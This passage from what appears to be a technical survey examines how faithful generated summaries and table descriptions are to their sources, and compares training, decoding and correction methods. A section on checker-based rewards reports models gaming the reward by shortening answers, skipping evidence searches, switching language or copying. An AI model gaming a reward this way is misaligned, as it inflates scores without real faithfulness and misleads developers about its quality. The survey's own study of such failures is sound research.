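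Text can be grammatical without containing unsupported content. For example, "Houston beat Denver" and "Denver beat Houston" are equally natural, but only one matches the game's box score.

*FEQA* (Durmus, He and Diab, 2020) tested fluency and faithfulness separately. Annotators first read sentences from summaries without the articles and decided whether each made sense. Others then compared a sample of the meaningful sentences with their articles. The researchers excluded any sentence that a system had copied straight from the article. The BertSum system scored highest on both questions for both news datasets, but on XSum it scored 90% for meaningfulness and only 61% for faithfulness. ToTTo's early models had a similar gap between fluency and faithfulness.

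Better models tend to be both more fluent and more faithful to the source. But good grammar is weak evidence that a particular sentence is supported, and it may even make an error harder to notice.

Deleting unsupported phrases can make a sentence ungrammatical, as when ToTTo's sentence about Gabriele Becker lost its verb. This conflict between faithfulness and fluency is minor, because a writer can repair the grammar without restoring the deleted content.

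### Similarity to human references

Similarity to references conflicts with faithfulness whenever the references contain things that the system's input lacks. Merimi and colleagues gave LLaDA only the highlighted cells of ToTTo tables. Adding example descriptions to the prompt raised its BLEU score but lowered its entailment score:

| Examples in the prompt | BLEU | Entailment by the table |
|---|---|---|
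| 0 | 11.3 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 21.5 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 21.8 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 22.0 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 20.7 | 0.57 |

Almost all of the gain in BLEU came from the first example, but going from one example to five lowered entailment by another 0.1.

One of the tables suggests why. Its highlighted cells gave a year (2016), a film (*Kids in Love*) and a role (Evelyn), but no actor. The reference names Alma Jodorowsky. LLaDA named Maisie Williams instead, and a version fine-tuned on ToTTo named Colin Hanks. If the examples in the prompt also named people who were missing from their tables, LLaDA would have learned from them to supply a name. Merimi and colleagues did not test this explanation. If it is right, the conflict comes from the data rather than from good writing, and adding the actor's name to the input should improve both scores.

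The study is small, and the size of the drop is uncertain. LLaDA has 8 billion parameters, while the other models compared have at most 1.3 billion. People labeled only 30 outputs per model, all written with three examples in the prompt, so they did not check the drop between zero and five examples. The percentages for LLaDA's error categories add up to 120%, and those for GPT-2, a much weaker model, add up to 90%. The paper also describes the examples as random in one place and as the most similar tables in another, which matters because a model could copy names from similar tables.

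The entailment score is imperfect too. GPT-2 without examples scored 0.52, the same as LLaDA with five examples, yet none of the 30 GPT-2 outputs that people checked was faithful. Part of LLaDA's drop in score may also come from more natural phrasing. The study is good evidence that BLEU can rise without any gain in faithfulness, but weaker evidence of how much more unsupported content LLaDA produced.

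Yuan and Zhang found a similar pattern for summaries. Across 12 combinations of models and prompting methods, similarity to the references correlated at −0.685 with an automatic faithfulness score. GPT-4.1 with a plain prompt did fairly well on both, so the correlation is a tendency among these systems, not a fixed limit. *GenerationPrograms* (2025) also reports that summaries made of copied sentences were the most faithful, while freely written ones were closest to the reference answers. Summaries made by selecting sentences and then rewriting them were nearly as faithful as the copied ones and closer to the references.

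### How copying raises faithfulness scores

Copying a sentence from a news article rarely introduces an error, so a system can raise its faithfulness score by paraphrasing less. Extractiveness, the degree to which a text copies its source's wording, therefore confounds comparisons of faithfulness. A system that is more faithful than another but also copies more may not paraphrase any more accurately.

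Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, built a control for the effect of copying on faithfulness. They used Gigaword, where a system writes a headline from the first sentence of an article. They divided the training examples into four groups by the share of each headline's words that also occur in the article, then trained a separate BART language model on each group. Plotting the four models gives a curve that shows how faithfulness rises with copying alone. A new method is an improvement only if it is more faithful than the curve shows for the same amount of copying.

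In the table below, three annotators judged each of 200 headlines per system. The control column comes from drawing straight lines between the four models:

| System | Words found in the article | Faithful | Control with equal copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the least copied quarter | 50.3% | 71.8% | – |
| Second quarter | 60.6% | 79.5% | – |
| Third quarter | 73.6% | 86.7% | – |
| Most copied quarter | 86.9% | 89.2% | – |
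| Trained on all the data | 76.1% | 83.3% | 87.1% |
| Loss truncation | 79.6% | 87.2% | 87.8% |
| Trained only on words judged to be supported | 78.2% | 86.3% | 87.5% |
| Selector | 64.6% | 84.2% | 81.7% |

Loss truncation, Kang and Hashimoto's method of dropping high-loss training examples, does no better than the control, although it scores 3.9 points higher than ordinary training. A developer could have done as well by training on headlines that copy more from the source.

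Ladhak and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement from such methods comes from extra copying, but their Gigaword numbers do not quite support this. Along the control curve, extra copying explains less than one point of the 3.9-point gain. The rest arises because the model trained on all the data was well below the curve. With only 200 headlines per system, differences of two or three points could also be due to chance.

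The selector is the only one of these systems above the curve. It takes one headline from each of the four control models and picks the least copied of those that a trained checker accepts. When the researchers used human judgments instead of the checker, the chosen headlines were 98% faithful and only 64% of their words came from the article. So for almost every article, at least one of the four models had written a faithful headline, and the difficulty was in recognizing it.

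Dreyer, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, varied the copying of a single trained model instead. While the model writes, their method multiplies the probability of a summary by a penalty for each copied run of words. For a run of length *n*, the penalty is

λ(*n*) = 2^(−*n*²/*h*²)

With *h* = 4, copying four words in a row halves the probability, and copying eight in a row divides it by 16. Two separate runs of four divide it only by four, so the penalty falls mainly on long copied passages. Inverting the penalty makes copying raise the probability instead.

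They applied this to versions of BART trained on two news datasets. Abstractiveness is their measure of how little a summary's wording overlaps with its article, and people judged whether the article supported one sentence from each summary:

| Setting | CNN/DailyMail: abstractiveness | Supported | XSum: abstractiveness | Supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for copying | 9.7% | 94.8% | 74.5% | 51.7% |
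| No change | 17.6% | 91.2% | 80.8% | 45.3% |
| Mild penalty (*h* = 4) | 43.5% | 87.0% | 84.0% | 43.7% |
| Strong penalty (*h* = 2) | 70.8% | 76.7% | 88.3% | 40.7% |

Within each dataset, less copying meant less support. To compare the models fairly, Dreyer and colleagues drew a trend line for each and read off the value at 50% abstractiveness. There, the CNN/DailyMail model was at 84.4% and the XSum model at 56.7%. The gap of 46 points between the unmodified models shrank to 28, so copying explains part of it but not most. The remainder fits what we know about XSum's references, which often contain information missing from the article. (The XSum model never got as low as 50% abstractiveness, so its figure is an extrapolation.)

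Dreyer and colleagues also combine the two measures into one score that gives support twice the weight of abstractiveness. The strong penalty scores best on CNN/DailyMail, even though almost a quarter of the sentences written under it were unsupported. Few readers would accept that rate in exchange for more original wording. Comparing systems at equal extractiveness avoids having to decide how much weight to give originality.

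Many readers don't consider copying a defect. *BLooP* (2026) describes a method that favors pairs of words from the source as a model writes. People rated the summaries as more faithful and no less readable, but the summaries contained only half as many of the new words that human writers had used.

Copying is a weaker safeguard for tables. Table cells do not contain sentences to copy, so the system must supply the verb and decide which team each number belongs to. A system limited to copied values also could not report that Houston won by 12 points, because the margin has to be calculated.

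### Templates

A template is a sentence with slots, such as "[winner] beat [loser] [score]", which a program fills from the data. Templates are the high-precision extreme of data-to-text generation. The template system that Wiseman and colleagues tested was far more accurate than their neural systems but had a much lower BLEU score.

Templates give up coverage and variety. They report only what their author anticipated, so a remarkable performance goes unmentioned if no rule covers it. They are also only as faithful as their fixed text, which in one program included invented next opponents. But a faulty rule produces the same kind of error each time, so a developer who finds the error can fix it permanently.

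Language models have made templates easier to produce. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Building Interpretable Rule-Based Data-to-Text Systems*, Warczyński, Lango and Dušek (2025) had a model write a Python program that turns data into text. On WebNLG's short descriptions, the program's output was closer to the references than text the same model wrote directly, and it contained fewer hallucinations than a fine-tuned BART's output. The program also runs in a fraction of the time on an ordinary processor.

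*LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch* (2025) reports a similar result for a program written by several cooperating agents. Neural models were still more fluent, and the program could still produce false statements. The trade-off may be worthwhile for weather bulletins or financial results, where the same few facts recur in every text, but it is less attractive for basketball reports, where the interesting facts change from game to game.

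### Whether true additions should count as errors

A strict standard of faithfulness also rules out additions that help the reader. In an example from *Hallucinated but Factual!* (Cao, Dong and Cheung, 2021), an article refers only to "Mr Juncker", while a model's summary calls him "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". The added title and first name are correct, and a reader outside Europe may need them.

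A check of 2,838 names, dates and numbers in 800 XSum summaries written by BART found that the article supported 67.7% of them. Another 15.5% were unsupported but true, 14.8% were unsupported and either false or impossible to confirm, and 1.9% misrepresented the article. About half of the unsupported details were therefore true. Maynez and colleagues found a much smaller share, probably because they judged whole summaries rather than single details and tested weaker models than BART.

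About half of the additions are false. Cao and colleagues trained a classifier to separate true details from false ones, mainly by comparing each detail's probability with and without the article. It was right 91% of the time, a modest gain over calling every detail true, which would have been right about 85% of the time.

Expert writing raises a different problem, since experts are expected to interpret the source. Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Literal Summarization*, studied notes that a language model wrote from 100 doctor-patient conversations. Their first judge, also a language model, flagged anything that nobody had said explicitly. Their second accepted medical synonyms and reasonable clinical inferences, and could look up terms in medical databases. The measured hallucination rate was 35.2% with the first judge, 9.1% with the second and 10.4% with human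 annotators.

Many of the first judge's objections were mistaken. It rejected "lisinopril" because the patient had called the drug by its brand name, Zestril, and "emesis" because he had said "vomiting". Both terms should pass the "according to" test for any reader who knows them. Accepting them assumes a medically trained reader but does not loosen the standard.

Other cases favor strictness. In the study's sample conversation, the doctor never says that the patient is "in no acute distress", but the second judge accepts the phrase as a standard summary. A later reader would take it as something the doctor had observed. The judge also accepts a possible referral to a specialist that the doctor never mentioned. The sample note gives the patient's age as 54, which appears nowhere in the conversation. It also records "15 pack-years" of smoking, although the patient said only that he had smoked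 for about 15 years. A pack-year means one pack a day for a year, so the model assumed that he smoked about a pack a day.

The close match between 9.1% and 10.4% is also limited evidence of agreement, because a judge and human annotators can flag equal numbers of claims without flagging the same ones. The researchers work for Augnito, a medical software company, which has an interest in a standard that makes such notes look more accurate.

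Requiring every statement to be supported by the source, and not just true, lets a reader check the text using the source alone. If a note mixes the doctor's findings with a model's inferences, someone has to investigate each statement to learn where it came from. A model's guess about a diagnosis could then pass into later records as the doctor's opinion.

### Which standard suits which use

Adding information that is not in the source is easiest to justify when someone can confirm it and easily correct a mistake. Strict faithfulness matters most when the text will serve as a record of what somebody said, did or measured. Labeling the additions can satisfy both needs, for example by listing possible diagnoses under a separate heading for the doctor to accept or delete.

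| Use | Suitable standard |
|---|---|
| Medical notes, legal summaries and financial results | Strict support, with technical synonyms allowed and inferences labeled as suggestions |
| Answers to questions about a given document | Strict support, with a clear statement when the document lacks the answer |
| Published news and sports reports | True background allowed, once an editor or a second source has confirmed it |
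| Drafts that an expert will revise | Wider inference allowed, if the draft marks it |
| Research comparing how systems treat a source | Strict support, reported with coverage and extractiveness |

In the first group, a system should also avoid omitting an essential fact without notice when the fact is uncertain. If a model cannot distinguish whether the patient said "penicillin" or "penicillamine", it should prompt the doctor to check the recording. The check takes a few seconds and avoids both a false entry and a missing allergy.

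## Training and decoding methods that raise faithfulness

Developers can raise faithfulness by changing the training data, the training objective, how the model picks each word, or how the finished text is processed. Many of these methods date from when systems learned to write from noisy pairs of tables and texts. Some solve a problem that current models no longer have, because they can describe a table without such training.

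### Selecting clean training examples

ToTTo's annotators cleaned their references by hand. It is cheaper to have a program find references that are already clean. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Faithfulness in Open Domain Table-to-text Generation from an Entity-centric View*, tried this on WikiPerson, which pairs tables about people with descriptions of about four sentences. Their program finds the names, places, dates and other entities in each reference and tries to match them with the table. It then ranks the references by

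*h* = (entities with no match in the table) / (length of the reference)

and keeps those with the lowest scores. Annotators confirmed 93.7% of the program's decisions about unsupported entities, but the program cannot detect an unsupported verb or adjective.

The researchers fine-tuned BART on different selections. In the table, the number of unsupported entities per text is their rate per token multiplied by the average length:

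| Training examples | PARENT | Unsupported entities per text | Table records covered | Length in tokens | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 52.54 | 8.1 | 98.3% | 81.6 | 31.16 |
| Random 5% | 52.46 | 5.8 | 98.4% | 61.7 | 26.76 |
| Cleanest 5% | 59.25 | 0.8 | 98.9% | 46.7 | 11.80 |
| Cleanest 1% | 49.66 | 0.5 | 90.3% | 32.1 | 7.40 |

When trained on the cleanest 5% of examples, BART scored almost 7 PARENT points higher than when trained on all the data, and its output covered just as much of the table in a little over half the length. BLEU fell by more than 60% because the test references still contain the additions that the model had stopped making. The drop in unsupported entities may be overstated because the same measure was used to select the examples, but PARENT, a separate measure, also improved. When trained on only the cleanest 1%, the model began to leave out table records.

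Selecting the cleanest training examples works less well for a model that also has to learn the language from them. *Controlled Hallucinations* trained a model without pretraining on the cleanest 20% of WikiBio. PARENT precision barely rose, from 75.9 to 76.3, and PARENT recall fell from 42.0 to 37.7.

Liu and colleagues also tried truncating references, because sentences near the end tend to contain the most unsupported content. Keeping only the first sentence reduced BART's unsupported entities to about 1.1 per text, but coverage fell to 75.4%. Selecting faithful references worked clearly better than truncation.

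Another of their methods changes the input and leaves the references whole. During training, the model receives the table, a plan of which records go in which sentence, and every entity in the reference, including those missing from the table, so it never has to learn to produce a name it was not given. In use, it receives only the table and a plan. Judges marked 8.1% of the words in its texts as unsupported, compared with 20.9% after ordinary training, and the texts still covered 99.7% of the records. Thomson and colleagues had also added missing information to basketball data, but their system needed that information every time it wrote a report.

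### Dropping examples with a high loss

Matching entities requires a source and a text that use the same names. Loss truncation, the method of Kang and Hashimoto, needs only the model's own loss on each example:

1. Train on all the examples for a while, until the losses say something about the examples.
2. From the losses on the last 10,000 examples, estimate the cutoff that a share *c* of them exceed.
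3. Skip any example above the cutoff, and keep updating the cutoff as training continues.

On Gigaword, the method used a *c* of 0.6. Only about 35% of the sampled headlines contained new facts, so the method must also have discarded many supported headlines.

The theoretical argument for the method uses the total variation distance *D*, which is 0 if nobody could tell the model's texts from human ones and 1 if an ideal judge always could. Kang and Hashimoto prove that

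*D*² ≤ ½ KL(*p*_kept ‖ *p*_θ) + 2*c* + *c*²

where *p*_kept is the distribution of the examples that remain. Lowering the loss on those examples therefore lowers an upper limit on *D*. But with *c* = 0.6, the last two terms add up to 1.56. Since *D*² can never exceed 1, the inequality then holds for any model and guarantees nothing. It only becomes informative when *c* is below about 0.41, so the case for the setting they used rests on the experiments.

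In those experiments, the trained model wrote many headlines, and a program picked one at random from the 10% with the lowest loss. Crowd workers rated how much of each headline's information was in the article. The selected headlines averaged 3.79, compared with 3.51 for an ordinary model using beam search (which keeps several likely candidates as it writes) and 3.63 for the human headlines. The selection step made the headlines much more alike, lowering their diversity score from 0.88 to 0.12. Workers did not rate the truncated model without the selection step, so we cannot tell how much of the gain came from truncation. In Ladhak and colleagues' later comparison, truncation did no better than training on headlines that copied more from the article.

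Dropping a whole example also wastes its supported words. In the headline about Microsoft's software upgrade, only "Thursday" was missing from the source. *Training Dynamics for Text Summarization Models* (2021) instead drops individual high-loss tokens after 5,000 steps of ordinary training. Summaries became more factual while remaining about as abstractive. Rebuffel and colleagues similarly argue that one label for a whole example is too coarse for tables, because a reference usually departs from its source in particular words.

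### Labeling examples by how much they add

*Controlled Hallucinations* labels noisy examples instead of discarding them. A program scores each reference for unsupported content, sorts the references into five equal groups and adds each reference's group label to its input. At generation time, the input always carries the label of the cleanest group. The model can learn fluent English from all the references while associating most of the unsupported content with the other labels.

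The simpler of two scores is the share of the reference's words that do not occur in the source. The other applies the comparison with and without the source to training data. It uses one model that sees the source *x* and another that has seen only the references:

*h*(*x*, *y*) = (1/|*y*|) × (number of words *y*ₜ that the first model failed to predict and the second found more likely)

Suppose the table lists a man's profession as writer but gives no nationality, and the reference calls him "a French writer". The model with the table assigns "writer" a high probability as the next word and "French" almost none. The model without the table assigns a small probability to every nationality. "French" is therefore more likely under the second model than the first, so it counts as an addition. "Footballer" would not count as an addition for a man whose table lists only football clubs, because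 the model with the table can predict it, although the word-overlap score would penalize it.

People rated the outputs for 200 WikiBio tables:

| Model | Fluent | Faithful | Faithful or mostly faithful | Table cells conveyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 90% | 51% | 67% | 4.5 |
| Label from word overlap | 93% | 76% | 82% | 4.3 |
| Label from the two models | 96% | 66% | 80% | 4.5 |

The second kind of label raised faithfulness without reducing coverage or fluency. PARENT's F1 score does not reflect this improvement, as it fell from 51.8 without labels to 50.9 with them.

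Users can easily ask a current chat model to be faithful to its source, but the gains are small. Lee, Park and Lim (2026), in *Two Views, Two Strengths*, told six open models to follow a passage even if it contradicted their knowledge. This raised scores by 3.4 points on one set of altered passages and 1.2 on another, compared with a plain instruction to use the passage.

### Training a model to recognize false sentences

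*R2D2* (Nan, Flores and colleagues, 2022) trains a model with false sentences to avoid as well as the usual sentences to imitate. For example, one table lists Assyrian kings, and a correct sentence describes Sargon as the predecessor of Puzur-Ashur II. A program makes a false version either by substituting another name from the same column, such as Erishum I, or by letting the model finish the sentence and using the model's wrong answer, in this case "Sargon II".

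The training loss has three parts. The model gets the usual log loss on the true sentence. For each replaced word in a false sentence, it gets an unlikelihood loss,

−log(1 − *p*(word))

which is 0.11 if the model gives the wrong word a probability of 0.1 and 2.30 if it gives it 0.9. Finally, the model has to classify sentences, or each word in them, as original or replaced.

The gains for T5-base were modest. On questions about tables, the share of answers that an entailment model accepted rose from 74.8% to 77.9%, and BLEU rose by a point. On LogicNLG, whose sentences require comparisons and counts, the entailment model's acceptance rate rose from 84.1% to 85.6%. The share of sentences accepted by a checker that translates them into queries rose from 46.0% to 50.8%, but PARENT fell by a point. The method also assumes that swapping a name makes a sentence false. In a sentence such as "Houston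 won more games than Denver", another team's name could be just as correct, and training would then teach the model to avoid a true statement.

### Preferences and rewards from a checker

A checker can also judge whole texts that the model writes during training. In preference training, the checker compares two outputs for the same source, a more faithful *y*⁺ and a less faithful *y*⁻. A common loss is

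−log σ(β[Δ(*y*⁺) − Δ(*y*⁻)])

where Δ(*y*) is the change in the text's log-probability since training began, σ is the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the model should separate the two. The loss falls as the faithful text becomes more likely relative to the other. Reinforcement learning uses the checker's score directly as a reward *r* and maximizes

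average of *r*(*x*, *y*) − β KL(*p*_θ ‖ *p*_start)

The second term penalizes the model for moving far from where it started.

Both approaches train the model to score well on the checker, and that score can keep rising after faithfulness has stopped improving. If the reward is the share of claims that the source supports, a model can raise it by leaving out doubtful claims, as in the example of the ten claims. If the checker cannot detect wording that puts Isaiah Thomas on the wrong team, training won't discourage that wording.

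*What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?* (2026) documents a chain of such failures in a system that searches for evidence to answer medical questions. With a GPT-based checker supplying the reward, the average answer shrank from 394 to 130 characters, because a shorter answer has fewer claims to contradict. A penalty for very short answers brought the length back to 216, but by then the model had stopped searching for evidence in 98% of cases. A bonus for searching raised the search rate to 96.6%, but answers shrank again, to 141 characters. Under another setting, the model switched to Chinese until the prompt told it to answer in English. Halving the weight of the checker's reward did not solve the problem. A weaker checker avoided the pattern, but one system is not enough to show that weaker checkers are generally safer.

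Models can also earn a high reward by copying. According to *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026), models trained on faithfulness rewards learn to copy their sources, and common defenses only shift the problem elsewhere. The paper cites theoretical work showing that penalizing a model for moving away from its starting point does not stop it from exploiting the checker if the checker's errors are occasionally very large. It also cites a study of AI search engines in which answers with more precise citations contained more copied text and seemed less useful to readers.

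Developers who train a model with a faithfulness checker should track the length, coverage and extractiveness of its outputs, and test those outputs with human evaluators or a checker not used in training.

### Learning from texts that a larger model writes

A large model can write new references for training a smaller one, a process called distillation. The large model writes from the same input that the small model will receive, so its texts should contain fewer outside facts than a journalist's report. *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* tested this on QUINTD's five kinds of data, which have no reference texts.

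The larger model, or teacher, was Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned on about 40,000 human-written descriptions from WebNLG. To build training data, the researchers started with 100 inputs of each kind and created more by taking subsets of each record's facts and by altering some of the values. The teacher described every version, which produced 51,000 examples for ice hockey alone. The researchers then trained the student, Qwen3-1.7B, on these descriptions with the ordinary log loss.

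GPT-5.1 then marked the errors in texts about 100 new inputs of each kind:

| Errors per text | Wikidata entities | Ice hockey | Weather | Phones | Health charts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B model, prompted only | 0.74 | 1.38 | 6.10 | 1.22 | 2.11 |
| 1.7B model, trained on WebNLG | 0.37 | 1.49 | 16.66 | 2.16 | 2.61 |
| 1.7B model, distilled | 0.10 | 0.03 | 4.47 | 0.87 | 0.36 |
| Its 32B teacher | 0.09 | 0.02 | 1.86 | 0.65 | 0.43 |
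| Qwen3-32B, prompted only | 0.45 | 0.63 | 2.53 | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4.1, prompted only | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.76 | 1.05 | 0.53 |

The distilled model made fewer errors than GPT-4.1 on everything except weather. The paper claims that it also beat the prompted Qwen3-32B on everything except weather, but for phones this holds only for a different version of the distilled model, whose teacher was not trained on WebNLG.

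Varying the existing inputs helped more than adding new ones. The student's average error across all the systems, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.20 when training started from 500 real inputs of each kind, without subsets or altered values. It fell to 0.10 with 100 inputs and these artificial versions of them.

A student model could lower its error count by writing less, so the researchers had GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score how much relevant content the texts conveyed for 60 of the test inputs. The distilled model covered more than either of the other 1.7B models and nearly as much as the teacher. Three human annotators also ranked it first overall for faithfulness on those inputs.

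Distillation reduced additions far more than misreadings. The distilled model averaged 0.05 uncheckable statements per text, compared with 0.53 for the same model without training, but it still made 1.13 factual errors per text, while the large models made between 0.14 and 0.50. About three quarters of the distilled model's errors were in the weather forecasts, which require summarizing many measurements from inputs that average 3,300 tokens. Wang's experiment with trimmed basketball reports also suggested that clean references mainly stop a model from adding things.

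### Context-aware decoding

Decoding methods leave the model's weights alone and change how it picks the next token. Context-aware decoding, which Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Trusting Your Evidence*, turns the diagnostic comparison with and without the source into a rule for writing. At each step, it multiplies the ordinary probability of every token *w* by the ratio of its probabilities with and without the source, raised to a power *a*:

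score(*w*) = *p*_with(*w*) × (*p*_with(*w*) / *p*_without(*w*))^*a* = *p*_with(*w*)^(1+*a*) / *p*_without(*w*)^*a*

Dividing each score by the total over all tokens gives the new probabilities. With *a* = 0, nothing changes.

In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, a document says that Argentina won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022. Asked how many times Argentina had won, LLaMA answered "Two", which had been true when its training data ended. Suppose these are the only two possible answers, with the following invented probabilities, and *a* = 1:

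| Answer | With the document | Without it | Score | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4² / 0.1 = 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Two | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6² / 0.9 = 0.4 | 0.2 |

The document made "Three" four times as likely, but still less likely than the remembered answer. The rule increases that shift, and here any *a* above about 0.23 would make "Three" the more likely answer.

Shi and colleagues used *a* = 0.5 for summaries and 1 for questions where the source contradicts the model's memory. The gains were large for models without instruction training. LLaMA-30B's score on an automatic measure of factual consistency rose from 76.8 to 87.8 on CNN/DailyMail, and its accuracy on questions with altered passages rose from 9.6% to 37.7%. FLAN-T5 11B, which was trained to follow instructions, gained much less. Its score rose from 90.4 to 93.1 on the summaries, and its accuracy rose from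 73.0% to 77.1% on the questions. When the passages were unaltered, its accuracy fell from 85.5% to 82.5%.

### Where contrasting with memory fails

The loss on unaltered passages follows from the formula, which gives a large boost to a wrong word found in the source but none to a correct word that the model already predicts without it. Lee and colleagues give the example of a passage listing "Rashida Jones as Zooey Rice" and a question about who plays the character. Llama 3.1 8B ordinarily answers "Rashida Jones", but with context-aware decoding it answers "Zooey Rice". If the actor's name had a probability of 0.90 with the passage and 0.80 without it, its score at *a* = 1 would be about 1.0. If the character's name had probabilities of 0.05 and 0.001, its score would be about 2.5.

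The method also cannot correct a misreading. Suppose a model miscounts the rows of a table and gives the wrong total a probability of 0.5 and the right one 0.4, while without the table it gives each 0.01. The method then scores the wrong total 25 and the right one 16, which increases the wrong total's lead.

Lee and colleagues' own method tries to keep the gains without the damage. They noticed that removing a passage from a prompt also removes the instruction to use it, so the usual comparison changes two things at once. They separate them:

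score(*w*) = ℓ(*w*) + γ_D[ℓ(*w*) − ℓ_D(*w*)] + γ_E[ℓ(*w*) − ℓ_E(*w*)]

Here ℓ is the log-probability under the full prompt, ℓ_D is the log-probability when the instruction tells the model to ignore the passage, and ℓ_E is the log-probability when a passage from another example replaces the real one. Changing the passage shifted predictions about 22 times as much as changing the instruction. But the effect of the instruction was concentrated on passages that contradicted the model's memory, so the instruction contrast could have a larger weight (γ_D = 1) than the passage contrast (γ_E = 0.5) without doing much harm on other passages.

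The results are averages over six models, including four from the Qwen3 family:

| Decoding method | Passages that contradict memory | Ordinary passages |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 60.3 | 74.7 |
| Context-aware decoding | 68.1 | 72.6 |
| Version that adapts *a* to the size of the disagreement | 63.4 | 74.8 |
| Separate contrasts | 67.4 | 75.5 |

Of the ordinary answers that sampling got right, context-aware decoding got 7.1% wrong and the separate contrasts got 3.7% wrong. Generation with the separate contrasts takes 3.1 times as long. All these tests used short answers, so they do not show how the methods perform on long summaries or reports.

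A gate can also control when the contrast is applied. *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (Tao and Agrawal, 2026) keeps the prediction made without the source if it is similar to the one made with the source and the model is confident. Otherwise it uses the prediction made with the source, and applies a contrast only if that prediction is uncertain. The contrast was needed for only 1% to 2% of tokens, and the gated method did better than always contrasting.

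However, their goal was correct answers, which can conflict with faithfulness. In one example, a passage about US-China relations mentions a 1978 announcement but not the date relations were normalized. The gated method answers "January 1, 1979" from memory, which is correct but not supported by the passage.

### Favoring words from the source

Zhang and colleagues' Context-Fidelity Boosting adds a bonus δ to the score of every token that occurs in the source, before the model turns the scores into probabilities. A bonus of 1 multiplies a source token's odds against any token outside the source by *e*, about 2.7. If a source token has a probability of 0.30 and its only rival, a token outside the source, has 0.70, the bonus raises the source token to 0.54.

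A fixed bonus ignores how much the source matters for a given text. The second version therefore sets

δ = δ_min + (δ_max − δ_min) × *D*

where *D* is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's predictions with and without the source. A third version also gives a larger share of the bonus to words that the model is attending to or that are close in meaning to the rest of the source.

On 100 news summaries and 100 questions with altered passages, three annotators gave the third version 4.31 out of 5 for faithfulness, compared with 3.82 for context-aware decoding. Fluency was about the same, at 4.18 and 4.15. But on the full set of questions with altered passages, the third version was much less accurate. With Llama 3 8B, it answered 32.4% correctly, compared with 58.5% for context-aware decoding and 86.5% for the version that adapts *a*. The bonus makes words from the source more likely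 but does nothing specific to make a remembered answer less likely. The main comparisons also leave out ordinary decoding, so they don't show how much any of these methods improves on it.

For tables, the bonus has the same weaknesses as PARENT's word overlap, because it does not account for which row a value belongs to and does not help with calculated numbers.

The fixed bonus adds almost no computation. Zhang and colleagues report that the second version also adds very little, under 0.003%, but this figure seems to omit the run without the source that the method needs to compute *D*. Context-aware decoding needs such a run for every token, which roughly doubles the computation.

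### Correcting a finished text

A checker can flag unsupported claims after the text is complete, and a program or model can then replace or delete them. Unlike the decoding methods, this does not require access to the generating model's probabilities.

*Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) tested replacing unsupported details in BART's summaries of XSum articles. The program looks for names, dates and numbers that are missing from the article and tries substitutes of the same type that appear in it. A classifier trained on correct summaries and copies with swapped details then chooses among the versions, including the original. One summary said that Ban Ki-moon won a second term as UN secretary-general in 2007, and the program correctly changed the date to 21 June 2011.

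The method changed 13.3% of the summaries. Two annotators judged 95 of them before and after:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 23.8% | 59.5% |
| Extrinsic hallucination | 71.7% | 9.2% |
| Intrinsic hallucination | 1.7% | 29.1% |

Most extrinsic errors disappeared, but many became intrinsic ones. One summary said that Helmut Kohl had died at the age of 87. The article did not give his age, so the program replaced 87 with 39, a number that the article used for something else. The original age was true, and it would have been easier to identify as unsupported because 87 did not appear in the article, while 39 did. The program also changed "Three" to "Two" in a summary that had correctly inferred that an article was about three fugitives, because the article never stated the number.

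If the 95 summaries are typical, the method made about another 5% of BART's summaries faithful. It could have avoided the error about Kohl by deleting his age. Replacement makes sense only when the source gives a value for the same fact. A program correcting a basketball report can replace a wrong point total with the number in the player's row, but it should delete the mention of the next opponent if the data contain no schedule.

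Deleting the claims a checker flags as unsupported also removes correct content when the checker is wrong. Suppose 3% of 1,000 claims are unsupported, and a checker catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the supported claims. Deleting everything it flags removes 27 unsupported claims and about 49 supported ones. The error rate falls from 3% to about 0.3%, but 5% of the correct content is lost. Having a model revise the flagged claims instead could keep some of that content, but the revised text needs another check because revision can introduce new errors.

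### Which methods still help

Loss truncation, noise labels and shortened references are now mostly of historical interest. They were used when learning from bad references was the only way to get a system that could write, and the evidence for them comes from models far weaker than today's. The underlying advice to clean the references or add the missing data still applies when fine-tuning a model on existing texts.

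Distillation has the best recent evidence for data-to-text, and it suits an organization that needs a small, cheap model for one kind of report. Rewards from checkers are also still used, with the risks described above. Contrastive decoding still helps open models of up to 32 billion parameters when a passage contradicts what they learned in training, but its value for long descriptions of tables is unproven. It can't be used with many commercial models because they don't provide the probabilities of all possible tokens. For that reason, Tao and Agrawal could not apply any of these decoding rules to GPT-5.2.

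With such a model, a developer can still write a strict instruction, clarify the input, generate several drafts for a checker to choose from, and correct the result. Clarifying the input probably helps most with totals and comparisons, which the other methods hardly improve. If a program calculates Houston's 12-point margin and adds it to the data, the model only has to copy it.
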